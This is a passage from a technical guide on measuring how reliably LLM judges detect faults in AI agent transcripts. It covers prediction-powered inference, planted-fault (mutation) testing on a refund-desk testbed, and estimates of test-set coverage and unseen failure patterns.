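Prediction-powered inference uses a judge's verdicts on every transcript and human labels on a random sample of them. It starts with the judge's overall flag rate and adds the average difference between people and the judge in the sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all transcripts + (human rate in sample − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of all transcripts. In the human-labeled sample, people find violations in 7% and the judge flags 5%. The estimated violation rate across all transcripts is 6% + (7% − 5%), or 8%.

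PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all transcripts − judge's rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels, which gives an estimate of 7% in the example. PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance, so λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse. A poor judge therefore adds little noise, whereas a small J makes the Rogan–Gladen correction unstable. If the judge flags nothing, the estimate is the rate that people found.

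The labelled sample must represent the transcripts being judged. Lee and colleagues show that the original method becomes biased when the sample has a different failure rate from the rest, so last month's labels may not suit this month's traffic.

### Choosing which cases to label

Random samples can be unrepresentative by chance, especially when people can label only a few dozen cases. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to pick a more typical sample. Their method has four steps:

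- The judge and several other models score all the cases.
- A program calculates how closely the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores, on average.
- The program draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one whose average correlation is closest to that of the full set.
- People label this subset, and their labels show how closely the judge correlates with people.

Across 15 datasets and four correlation measures, Metric Match's average error was 18.7% lower than that of a single random subset. The method needs an estimated 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy, and would save an estimated $1,041.67 in expert time on one medical dataset. In tests of only whether a judge met a set threshold, it beat random selection in 65% of comparisons.

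Metric Match estimates correlation, not recall, and is designed to accept some bias in exchange for a smaller typical error. The cases it selects also lack the simple, known selection probabilities that the weighted estimate of missed failures needs. If the other models miss the same failures as the judge, their scores won't lead the program to prefer a subset that exposes those failures. Metric Match is therefore more useful for quickly checking general agreement than for finding silent failures.

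### What Google asks for

Google published its own method for auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
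- Use several judges, either with a separate judge for each criterion or with at least two different models grading the same output.

Repeated runs and a single kappa would both miss a class with zero recall. But a team that follows the guidance can calculate recall for each class from the same expert labels, if the experts also labelled a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed.

The labels need to be separate from those used to write the judge's prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining the prompt until the judge's verdicts consistently match a set of human labels, then testing the judge on new inputs. Agreement on the first set is a poor estimate of accuracy because the developer changed the prompt until the verdicts matched those labels.

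Google also suggests that comparing several models can reveal when evaluations are deteriorating, without immediate human review. This works only if the models do not deteriorate in the same way. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Even then, people need to label some of the cases that all the judges passed.

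## What do deliberately planted faults show about a judge?

When a random sample contains too few violations of some kind, an evaluator can put one known fault into a sound transcript and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The evaluator knows the right answer because they planted the fault. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) used this method on a judge of security reasoning because no true labels existed for errors in the reasoning.

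### From mutation testing to judges

The method comes from software engineering, where it is called mutation testing. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces it to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. To check whether a set of tests would catch bugs, a developer makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "and" replaced by "or". The tests "kill" a mutant if any of them gives a different result on it than on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original, which no test could kill.

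With judges, the transcript takes the place of the program and the judge takes the place of the tests. The evaluator works through these steps:

1. Choose a case and confirm that it is sound.
2. Make one change that breaks one known rule, for example by deleting the identity check.
3. Update everything that depends on the change, such as the results of later tool calls.
4. Check that the altered case contains the intended fault and no other.
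5. Give the judge the altered case and its clean twin, in separate calls with the same prompt.
6. Count the flags on both, for each type of fault.

Software testers run the original program before any mutant, because a test that fails on the original says nothing about the mutant. The clean twin serves the same purpose. Suppose a judge flags 45 of 50 planted faults, a recall of 90%. If it also flags 5 of the 50 clean twins, it can tell most of the faults from sound work. If it flags 43 of the twins, it is flagging nearly everything. Paired discrimination separates the two cases:

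paired discrimination = flag rate on planted faults − flag rate on their clean twins

The result, Youden's J calculated on matched pairs, is 0.80 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The two members of each pair share the same customer, task and wording, so a harder task or a longer transcript cannot explain a difference between the two rates.

### A support desk with exact labels

Hadi Mohammadi's testbed in *trajectory-judge* simulates a support desk that handles refund requests. A scripted agent always follows the procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, then either refund the authorised amount or escalate, and reply. The requests cover six situations, including full refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, and orders that the shop has already refunded. The refund tool pays out even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payment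 system would, so an agent can skip the check and still finish the task.

A program then edits one step of a correct run and replays the rest, so that every tool result is consistent with the edit. The final set has 400 transcripts, 100 of them clean and 50 with each of six fault types.

| Fault type | Edit | End state | Reply to customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Correct | Unchanged |
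| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that does not exist | Correct | Unchanged |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Correct unless a fee applied | Unchanged |
| Ignored observation | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | Wrong | Unchanged |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating | Wrong | Replaced by a holding message |
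| Invented promise | Adds a false statement to the reply | Correct | One sentence longer |

Mohammadi calls a fault "silent" if the run still ends in the right refund or escalation, and "loud" if it does not. Both terms describe a single fault by the agent, not a silent failure of the judge. The set contains 175 silent faults and 125 loud ones.

Five judges reviewed all 400 transcripts. The first was a program with eight rules. The second was Qwen2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters (14B), which received only the request and the final reply. The third was the same model used as a step-checking judge, which received the whole transcript and had to check each step against the procedure. The fourth was Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (8B), which received the same step-checking prompt. The fifth took a majority vote of three answers from the 14B step-checking judge.

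| Judge | Recall | False alarms on clean runs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Reply only, 14B | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Step-checking, 14B | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Step-checking, 8B | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Majority of three, 14B | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |

Paired discrimination here covers the 251 faults whose clean twins were among the 100 clean runs. The 8B judge has the highest recall and the worst discrimination because it flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts. Its F1 score was 0.85, about what a program would score by flagging every transcript, since three quarters of them are faulty. It named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct detections, so its output contained some information about the fault even though its decision to flag did not.

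### Recall without detection

Four of the six fault types leave the reply exactly as it was. On these, a judge that reads only the request and the reply receives the same input for the fault as for its clean twin. Its chance of flagging depends only on that input, so it must be the same for both:

P(flag | fault) = P(flag | same request and reply) = P(flag | clean twin)

The expected paired discrimination is therefore zero, however capable the model. In the experiment, the reply-only judge gave identical verdicts on all 151 such pairs. The argument does not apply to judges that can look up records.

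Yet its recall on these four fault types ranged from 34% to 76%, all of it because the judge tended to flag certain kinds of reply even when they were clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 clean escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. The two fault types with the highest recall could occur only where a refund was due, which is also where the judge flagged clean replies most often.

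When Mohammadi reran the judge two months later with the same model weights but newer serving software, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%. Discrimination was zero both times, so the judge could not tell faulty cases from sound ones in either run. A team that tracked only recall would have thought the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults.

Flag rates can overstate how well a judge detects faults, even when loud and silent faults are counted separately. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults, which spoil the outcome, and 45% of silent ones, but 55 of its 105 flags on loud faults were on transcripts whose reply was unchanged. Paired discrimination was 0.39 for loud faults and 0.05 for silent ones, and all of it came from early stops and invented promises, the two types that alter the reply. Results are easier to interpret when the evaluator records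 whether each fault affects the judge's input.

### Four invented promises

The 14B step-checking judge flagged every fault of the four types that leave the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. That is a very good result, but with only 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of real traffic were faulty, its precision could be between 55% and 100%.

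The same judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. The program that planted them chose from four sentences: a replacement is on its way, the agent has cancelled a linked subscription, the account has received a €10 voucher, or a courier will collect the item. The judge flagged the voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 cases. The 18% catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how the judge would handle a fifth sentence. The 50 cases are closer to four independent tests than to 50, so the usual confidence interval is too narrow.

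The judge had the evidence it needed. In one run, the reply mentioned a cancelled subscription that appeared in no tool result. The judge went through all six steps, said the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. By a keyword count, 39 of its 41 explanations for the promises it missed discussed the reply, and 11 of them mentioned the invented content and accepted it.

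Majority voting tripled the running time, from about 10 seconds to 30 per transcript, with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the invented promises. For 32 of these, none of the three answers flagged the transcript, so no voting rule could have caught them. For the other ten, one answer flagged it. Flagging a transcript whenever at least one answer flagged it would have raised recall on invented promises to 36% and false alarms to 2%, but Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the votes.

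### What the judge receives and what it has to do

The reply-only judge and the step-checking judge differed in their instructions as well as in what they received. To separate the two factors, Mohammadi tested all four combinations on the 14B model, and published predictions before running them. For the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, paired discrimination was:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
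|---|---|---|
| Receives the reply only | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Receives every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction helped unless the model was given the steps, and even then the effect depended on the fault. When given the steps but told only to judge the reply, the model flagged all 100 refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tools, which do no visible harm to the customer. Neither instruction solved the problem of invented promises. Discrimination there was 0.26 with the reply instruction and 0.18 with the step-checking one, a difference small enough to be chance.

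A judge can also flag a faulty case for the wrong reason. The step-checking judge named the wrong fault type in 74 of its 257 detections, though some of these were defensible, since requesting a policy for an invented product is also a useless call. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) scored whether a judge found the planted fault separately from its overall verdict on research claims. Two LLM judges found 342 and 319 of 553 planted faults, while a deterministic checker found all of them. On the cases both LLM judges completed, the one with a calculator found slightly more planted faults (318 against 307) but gave fewer correct verdicts (383 against 415). Which judge is better therefore depends on whether the user needs a correct verdict or a correct diagnosis.

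### Strict judges and better judges

Other studies with planted faults also show how easily a strict judge can be mistaken for a skilled one. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) altered GPT-4-Turbo's answers in 22 ways, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contained a fault and 516 had only a harmless change, such as a paraphrase. The five LLM judges missed more than half of the faults on average.

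Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo noticed more faults with a simple prompt than with a detailed rubric, but it was also more likely to change its score after a harmless edit. With the simple prompt, it changed its score for about 52% of the faulty answers and 29% of the harmlessly edited ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. With the rubric, the rates were 33% and 4%, a difference of 29 points. The rubric made the judge more lenient and, if anything, slightly better at telling a fault from a harmless edit.

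When it had a reference answer, Llama-3-70B gave a perfect score to at most 5% of the faulty answers, which made it seem the best judge, but it gave one to only 13% of the harmless paraphrases. Paraphrases are a useful control alongside the unaltered answer because they reveal a judge that reacts to any change from the expected wording.

The amount of material in one call can have a similar effect. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) gave judges one to eight planned actions at a time, ending in either a planted error or the correct action. In a simulated shop, Llama-3.3-70B caught 77% of the errors when it reviewed one action and 97% when it reviewed eight, but its false alarms on the matching cases without an error rose from 42% to 94%. Its discrimination, or ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, was highest with two actions, at 0.60, and almost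 zero with eight. All six judges in the study did best with one or two actions. The shop test had only 31 clean cases, but a second test with 200 showed the same general pattern.

Much of the problem arose because the judge did not receive the results of the earlier actions in the batch. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, the false alarm rate for batches of eight actions fell to 29% and discrimination rose to 0.49.

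In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) tested judges that compare a software design diagram with a written description and list the diagram's faults. They made 547 faulty diagrams using 11 mutation operators, such as removing a class or adding one from an unrelated field. A judge caught a planted fault if any issue on its list closely matched the fault's description. Across six combinations of model and prompt, the judges caught 82.4% of the faults, but the rate was 62% for missing attributes and 98% for attributes from an unrelated field. A test set with many easy faults can therefore raise the overall rate and hide a judge's weakness on harder ones.

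The kill rate alone also favoured judges that list many issues, because a long list is more likely to contain a match. GPT-5-mini killed 86.6% of the mutants and GPT-5.3-codex killed 87.1%. But when people checked the issues the judges reported on unaltered diagrams, only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's were valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's.

Delcourt and colleagues found that 11 of the 15 pairs of judges were in the same order by kill rate as by this human measure, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two measures. With only six judges, that correlation could easily be due to chance. The human measure was also uncertain, because annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the issues. Planted faults and human checks of unaltered cases measure different things here, and a team choosing a judge needs both.

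### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted faults are useful only if judges that catch more of them also tend to catch more real faults. Software engineers have studied the same question for mutants. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73% of them, tests that caught certain mutants also caught the real fault. Another 10% needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect.

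Faults planted automatically may be too easy for LLM judges to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 bugs that an LLM made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted by changing a single operator. One plausible explanation is that a swapped operator stands out, while a bug in generated code sits among lines that were all written to look right. The models rejected correct code at almost the same rate in both tests, 22% and 21%.

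Mohammadi's own check supports this. The 14B model played the support-desk agent in 60 episodes, and the rule-based program found faults in 13, all of them early stops. This was very different from the test set, which had an even mix of six fault types. However, the program cannot detect wrong tools or invented promises, so it may have missed some of the agent's faults.

The step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in its second run, but only 6 of the 13 real ones. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted stops always ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the matter. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 real stops, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that the program had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4.

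The difference between the two rates is 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking judge, so the large advantage of step-checking disappears in this sample. Thirteen faults are far too few to rank the judges, and the same model played both the agent and the judge. Still, the result is a good reason not to report recall on planted faults as the recall to expect in use.

Finding a similar fault in real runs can also confirm that a planted fault is worth testing. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 faults in the work of medical agents. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them but passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. A majority of the LLM judges caught 87% of all faults, and adding a rule-based checker raised the figure to 97%. The checker also flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted.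 In those nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that justified the decision, a fault much like the planted skipped checks.

A poor result on planted faults is more informative than a good one. A judge that passes nearly every obvious example of a skipped identity check will probably pass subtle ones too, but one that catches every obvious example may still miss the versions that real agents produce. Evaluators can make planted faults more representative of real ones by modelling them on failures found in real transcripts and writing each fault in many different ways.

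### When the test data is damaged

If a planted fault is harmless, a judge that correctly passes it is counted as having missed a fault. If one in ten planted faults is harmless, a perfect judge will have a measured recall of 90%. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants and found that 10 had barely made the diagram worse. For *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), three researchers checked a sample of 100 altered task descriptions and judged that 97 contained the intended defect and 86 read naturally.

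Damaged test cases can also make a judge appear to have a silent failure that it does not have. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which judges chose between a correct answer and a wrong one written by a language model. One judge, GLM, was right about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500. A further experiment seemed to explain it. On Turkish items, GLM scored 61% when DeepSeek had written the wrong answers and 100% when Gemini had.

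The cause was a software setting that limited the judges' output to five tokens (words or parts of words), enough for a verdict of "A" or "B". The same limit applied to DeepSeek when it wrote the wrong answers, but not to Gemini. When Ballı finally read the items, 81% of DeepSeek's wrong answers were the start of a polite opening such as "Of course", cut off after a few words. Another 12% repeated the correct answer exactly, so the judge was choosing between identical answers. With a limit of 300 tokens, nearly 99% of the items were valid and GLM's accuracy on them rose to 100%.

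More data had only made the false result look more certain, because every extra item had the same defect. *RTLReviewBench* had a similar false alarm. Most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those misses came from three defective test items. Nine of the twelve models missed no bugs on the remaining items.

Ballı relates this to the test oracle problem, the lack of an easy, automatic way to decide whether an output is correct. When a program plants a fault by a fixed rule, another program can compare the altered text with the original and confirm the change. Ballı tested this on 50 Turkish sentences, using a program that was supposed to replace a number in each but deliberately skipped 20. A simple text comparison identified all 20. This check works only for changes made by a rule, and it can confirm that the text changed but can't show that the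 change made it wrong.

When a language model writes the faulty cases, someone has to read them. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for each combination of language, prompt and generating model before calculating any results. A sample this small exposes widespread defects, but if only 5% of the items are bad, a sample of 20 will contain none of them about 36% of the time. The cases that the judge missed deserve a closer look, since a defective item is most likely to be among them. Reporting the average length of the items and the share that are fragments or copies of the correct answer also helps.

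## How can one measure which scenarios a test set covers?

Planted faults test only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant, so a test set of several thousand cases may contain no example of a kind that the judge misses. An evaluator can look for such gaps by comparing the test set with a written list of scenario classes, and by comparing that list with a random sample of real traffic.

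### Three measures of coverage

Suppose a team lists 60 scenario classes, made up of 6 fault types in each of 10 scenario families, such as refunds or cancellations. Its test set has 600 cases. Three figures describe different aspects of its coverage:

- Nominal coverage is the share of listed classes with at least one case. If 54 of the 60 classes have one, it is 90%.
- Supported coverage is the share of listed classes with enough cases to bound the judge's error. If the team requires 59 cases per class and only 3 classes have that many, it is 5%.
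- The unlisted share is the share of real traffic that falls in no listed class. If people sort a random sample of 400 real violations and 20 fit none of the 60 classes, it is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%.

The team could truthfully report 90% coverage, although it can bound the judge's miss rate in only three classes. It could reach 100% by deleting the six empty classes from its list. If those classes occur in real traffic, deleting them would raise the unlisted share, which is a good reason to report that share alongside the other two. The team can't calculate the unlisted share from the test set, because people chose the test cases with the list in mind.

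Coverage is different from the share of test cases that expose a failure. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports both for test sets that people built while refining a prompt. About 52% of the cases exposed a failure, and coverage of four listed categories averaged 58%.

### Building the list

Each class should share a feature that could change the judge's verdict. For a customer-service agent, the list might combine five such features:

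| Feature | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clause | 20 | Identity check, refund limit, allergy warning |
| Fault type | 6 | Skipped step, wrong amount, invented promise |
| Interaction length | 3 | Up to 4 customer turns, 5 to 9, 10 or more |
| Language | 2 | English, Mandarin |
| Location of the evidence | 4 | Final reply, earlier turn, tool result, company records |

The clauses come from the policy text. A clause with an exception needs separate classes for the ordinary case and the exception. Fault types should come partly from reading real transcripts, because the judge's rubric may leave some out, as it did in the food-ordering study.

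The location of the evidence is easy to forget, since it depends on the judge's input as well as on the transcript.

Whoever writes a test case can record its values at the same time. For cases sampled from real traffic, the person who assigns the values should not know the judge's verdict, because they may otherwise be tempted to create a separate class just for a surprising miss.

### Single values and pairs

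The five features have 35 values in total but 2,880 possible combinations (20 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 4). Few teams can test every combination, so software testers often settle for covering every value, or every pair of values, at least once:

single-value coverage = values that occur in at least one case / all listed values

pair coverage = pairs that occur together in at least one case / all possible pairs

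A "possible" pair is one that can occur in practice. Twenty cases could be enough to cover all 35 values. If every pair is possible, there are 380 pairs, and each case covers ten of them. Covering them all takes at least 120 cases, because the 20 clauses and 6 fault types form 120 pairs and each case covers only one of those.

The difference between single-value and pair coverage matters when a judge fails only on a combination of values. For example, a judge may detect skipped steps in short conversations and wrong amounts in long ones, but miss skipped steps in long conversations. A test set with full single-value coverage may not include any long conversation with a skipped step, while one with full pair coverage includes at least one.

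A set of test cases that covers every pair of values is called a pairwise covering array. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) give an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Nine test cases cover every valid pair, whereas testing every valid combination would take 34. They cite earlier analyses of fault reports which found that testing all pairs could have detected over 70% of faults, and testing all groups of three about 90%. In their own study of 295,624 test suites for conventional software, the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it found.

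These figures may not apply to language models. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It altered each image in 20 ways and each question in 20 ways, then tried all 400 combinations. For two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed with each alteration alone failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average over all tests would have hidden how many questions were affected.

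A pairwise covering array of 25 combinations found 53% and 57% of the affected questions for the two models, compared with about 43% for 25 combinations chosen at random. Starting with the strongest alterations found more, 65% and 68%, and starting with combinations that had often caused failures in other models found 80%. Wan and Wang attribute the covering array's weaker result to failures that depended on four factors at once: the type and strength of the image alteration, and the type and strength of the question alteration.

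*STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, treats testing every combination of features as infeasible. One of its baselines covers combinations of four features. For judges, covering every pair of feature values is a reasonable minimum, and any remaining test cases can go to combinations on which earlier judges failed.

### How many cases each class needs

One case per class or pair can expose a failure but gives little information about how often the judge fails. If a judge misses none of n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. This is the same calculation that gave the number of transcripts a reader needs.

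Bounding the rate at 5% takes 59 cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. With 6 fault types in 10 scenario families, that makes 60 × 59 = 3,540 cases. Other bounds have very different costs:

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Cases per class | Cases for 60 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 300 |
| 20% | 14 | 840 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,740 |
| 5% | 59 | 3,540 |
| 1% | 299 | 17,940 |

These numbers hold only if the judge misses nothing. If it misses one case in a class, that class needs 93 cases instead of 59 to bound the miss rate at 5%. Pairing each of the 3,540 planted faults with a matching case without the fault brings the total to 7,080 verdicts.

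The number of cases needed per class also grows with the number of classes. A judge with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of making no misses in 59 cases. If its miss rate were 5% in all 60 classes, about three of them would probably show no misses by luck. To be 95% confident that all 60 bounds hold, a simple correction raises the requirement to 139 cases per class, or 8,340 in total.

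The cases must also be independent, which the 50 invented promises in *trajectory-judge*, built from only four sentences, were not.

Far fewer cases are enough to reveal large gaps in what a judge detects. A judge that misses half of the faults in a class has a 97% chance of missing at least one of five cases. A team can start with five cases in each of the 60 classes and investigate every miss, then increase the number to 59 or more in the classes where a missed failure would do the most harm.

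### A coverage matrix for benchmarks

A team that relies on published benchmarks needs to know which classes those benchmarks can test. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew up a matrix for six benchmarks in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. They broke down the judge's accuracy by eight conditions.

Four of the eight conditions concern the error in the worse answer, which may invent a fact, reverse a logical relationship, turn a qualified statement into an absolute one (an overclaim), or leave out an essential caveat, such as a reason not to take a drug (an omission). Three more test whether the judge still chooses correctly when the answers' style, length or order changes. The eighth tests whether the judge's explanation identifies the actual error.

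| Condition | JudgerEva | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | RewardBench | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Direct | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | – |
| Reversed logic | Direct | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | – |
| Overclaim | Direct | – | – | – | – | – |
| Omission | Direct | – | – | – | – | – |
| Style | Direct | Augmented | – | – | – | Direct |
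| Length | Direct | Augmented | – | – | – | – |
| Order | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Explanation | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |

"Approximate" means that a group of tasks stands in for the condition, for example reasoning tasks for logical errors. "Augmented" means that the researchers had to generate altered versions of the answers. Only JudgerEva, which they built with planted errors, covers overclaims and omissions. A judge could do well on the other five benchmarks even if no one had tested whether it notices a missing condition.

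Li and colleagues tested seven judges. On a subset of 245 difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 89.7%, but chose correctly on only 59.2% of omissions, where guessing would give 50%. The subset contains only items that at least one judge got wrong, so 59.2% does not estimate the model's accuracy on omissions in general.

The full set of 2,092 items, including 523 omissions, gives a fairer picture than the difficult subset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy of the seven judges, 97%, but was the worst at noticing a missing condition, getting 86% of omissions right. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall accuracy, 71%, but got 95% of omissions right. Claude's deficit on omissions was smaller on the full set than on the difficult subset.

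A third set of 139 items did not depend on the judges' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the highest overall accuracy, but scored only 36.7% on 30 omissions. That figure is hard to interpret because another model had made these items difficult by adding a minor flaw to each correct answer and some correct statements to each faulty one. Preferring the "faulty" answer may therefore sometimes have been reasonable.

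The study also shows why each class needs its own error rates. Li and colleagues used each judge's error rates over the full set to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to overall accuracy and to the four kinds of error. Of the 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%, which is impossible. The researchers attribute this to the items for each kind of error being easier than the full set.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

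A list can contain only classes that someone has thought of or encountered. A random sample of failures can indicate how much is still missing. Suppose people sort all 400 violations in the earlier sample into patterns, creating new patterns for the 20 that fit no listed class. The Good–Turing estimate uses the patterns that occur exactly once:

share of failures in unseen patterns ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of patterns seen once and n is the number of sampled failures. To see why this works, suppose one failure is removed at random. If its pattern occurs nowhere else in the sample, that pattern would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 399. The chance of picking such a failure is f₁ / n. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking.

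A second formula, which Anne Chao published in 1984, gives a lower bound on the number of unseen patterns. It also uses f₂, the number of patterns seen exactly twice:

unseen patterns ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If 12 patterns occur once and 6 occur twice among 400 failures, the Good–Turing estimate is that 12 / 400, or 3%, of failures belong to unseen patterns. About three of the next 100 failures should therefore have a pattern that was absent from the first 400. Chao's estimated lower bound on the number of unseen patterns is 144 / 12, or 12. For longer projections, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the Good–Turing estimator that also counts items seen twice or more.

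Both results are imprecise. Esty's large-sample formula from 1983 puts the standard error of the Good–Turing estimate at √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n, which is 1.2 percentage points here and gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 5.4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of patterns, but with 400 cases it allows an error of up to 26 percentage points. Chao's bound is sensitive to small changes in the counts. It would be about 6 with 10 patterns seen once and 8 seen twice, and about 25 with 14 seen once and 4 seen twice.

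*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes f₁ / n as a conservative bound for deciding whether to release software. However, the estimate is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was too low in 47% of runs. A team that needs an upper limit should use the top of a confidence interval.

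### What the estimates assume

The most important assumption is that the failures are independent random draws from real traffic. A list of known bugs with one entry per bug violates this assumption, since every pattern would occur once and the estimate would be 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against public bug archives for this reason. Test conversations generated by a program also violate it, because the estimate would describe failures the program has yet to produce, which may differ from those customers run into.

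People must also find the failures without relying on the judge's flags, because otherwise the estimate could be close to zero even if the judge had a complete blind spot. If 10% of transcripts contain a violation, finding 400 violations by random sampling takes about 4,000 labelled transcripts. If the team sampled flagged and passed transcripts at different rates, the simple formulas no longer apply.

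The sorting rule must also stay fixed. If one person treats every invented promise as the same pattern and another separates vouchers from replacements, the second person will find more patterns that occur once and get a higher estimate. Two people can sort part of the sample independently to test whether the rule is clear enough. A low estimate applies only to the traffic sampled, and a new product feature can introduce new patterns.

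### Weighting classes by traffic

Supported coverage counts a rare class and a common one equally. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, instead add up the shares of traffic in all classes that have fewer than a chosen number of cases, τ:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all classes x with N(x) < τ

P(x) is the share of traffic in class x, and N(x) is the number of cases in that class. In the example, 57 of the 60 classes had fewer than 59 cases. If those 57 classes account for 40% of real violations, the blind-spot mass is 40%, although supported coverage is only 5%. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each class by the harm an error would do, so that an allergy warning can count for more than a lapse in tone.

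Overall accuracy splits along the same line:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-tested classes + B × accuracy in the rest

If the blind-spot mass is 40% and accuracy in the well-tested classes is 98%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to 99%, because the tests provide little evidence about the other classes.

With τ set to 5, the researchers found a blind-spot mass of about 95% in both data from wearable motion sensors and records of 275 hospital admissions. Neither dataset involved a judge. The researchers take the similar results as evidence of a general problem in machine learning, but the figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the data. The sensor data contained 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, or about 140 per activity on average. The researchers got the 95% figure only after subdividing the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity.

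The paper presents the method as a Good–Turing framework, but its results use each class's observed frequency as P(x). Unseen classes therefore get a P(x) of zero and add nothing to the blind-spot mass. The researchers also took P(x) and N(x) from the same data. To assess a judge's test set, a team would need to take P(x) from a random sample of real traffic and N(x) from the test set, then add the Good–Turing estimate for unseen patterns.

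### Automatic coverage criteria

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage without a hand-written list. Neuron coverage counts how many of a model's internal units a test set activates. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such criteria on five language models. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the inputs, but inputs designed to cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than random noise did. A rise in neuron coverage is therefore little evidence that a test set will find more failures.

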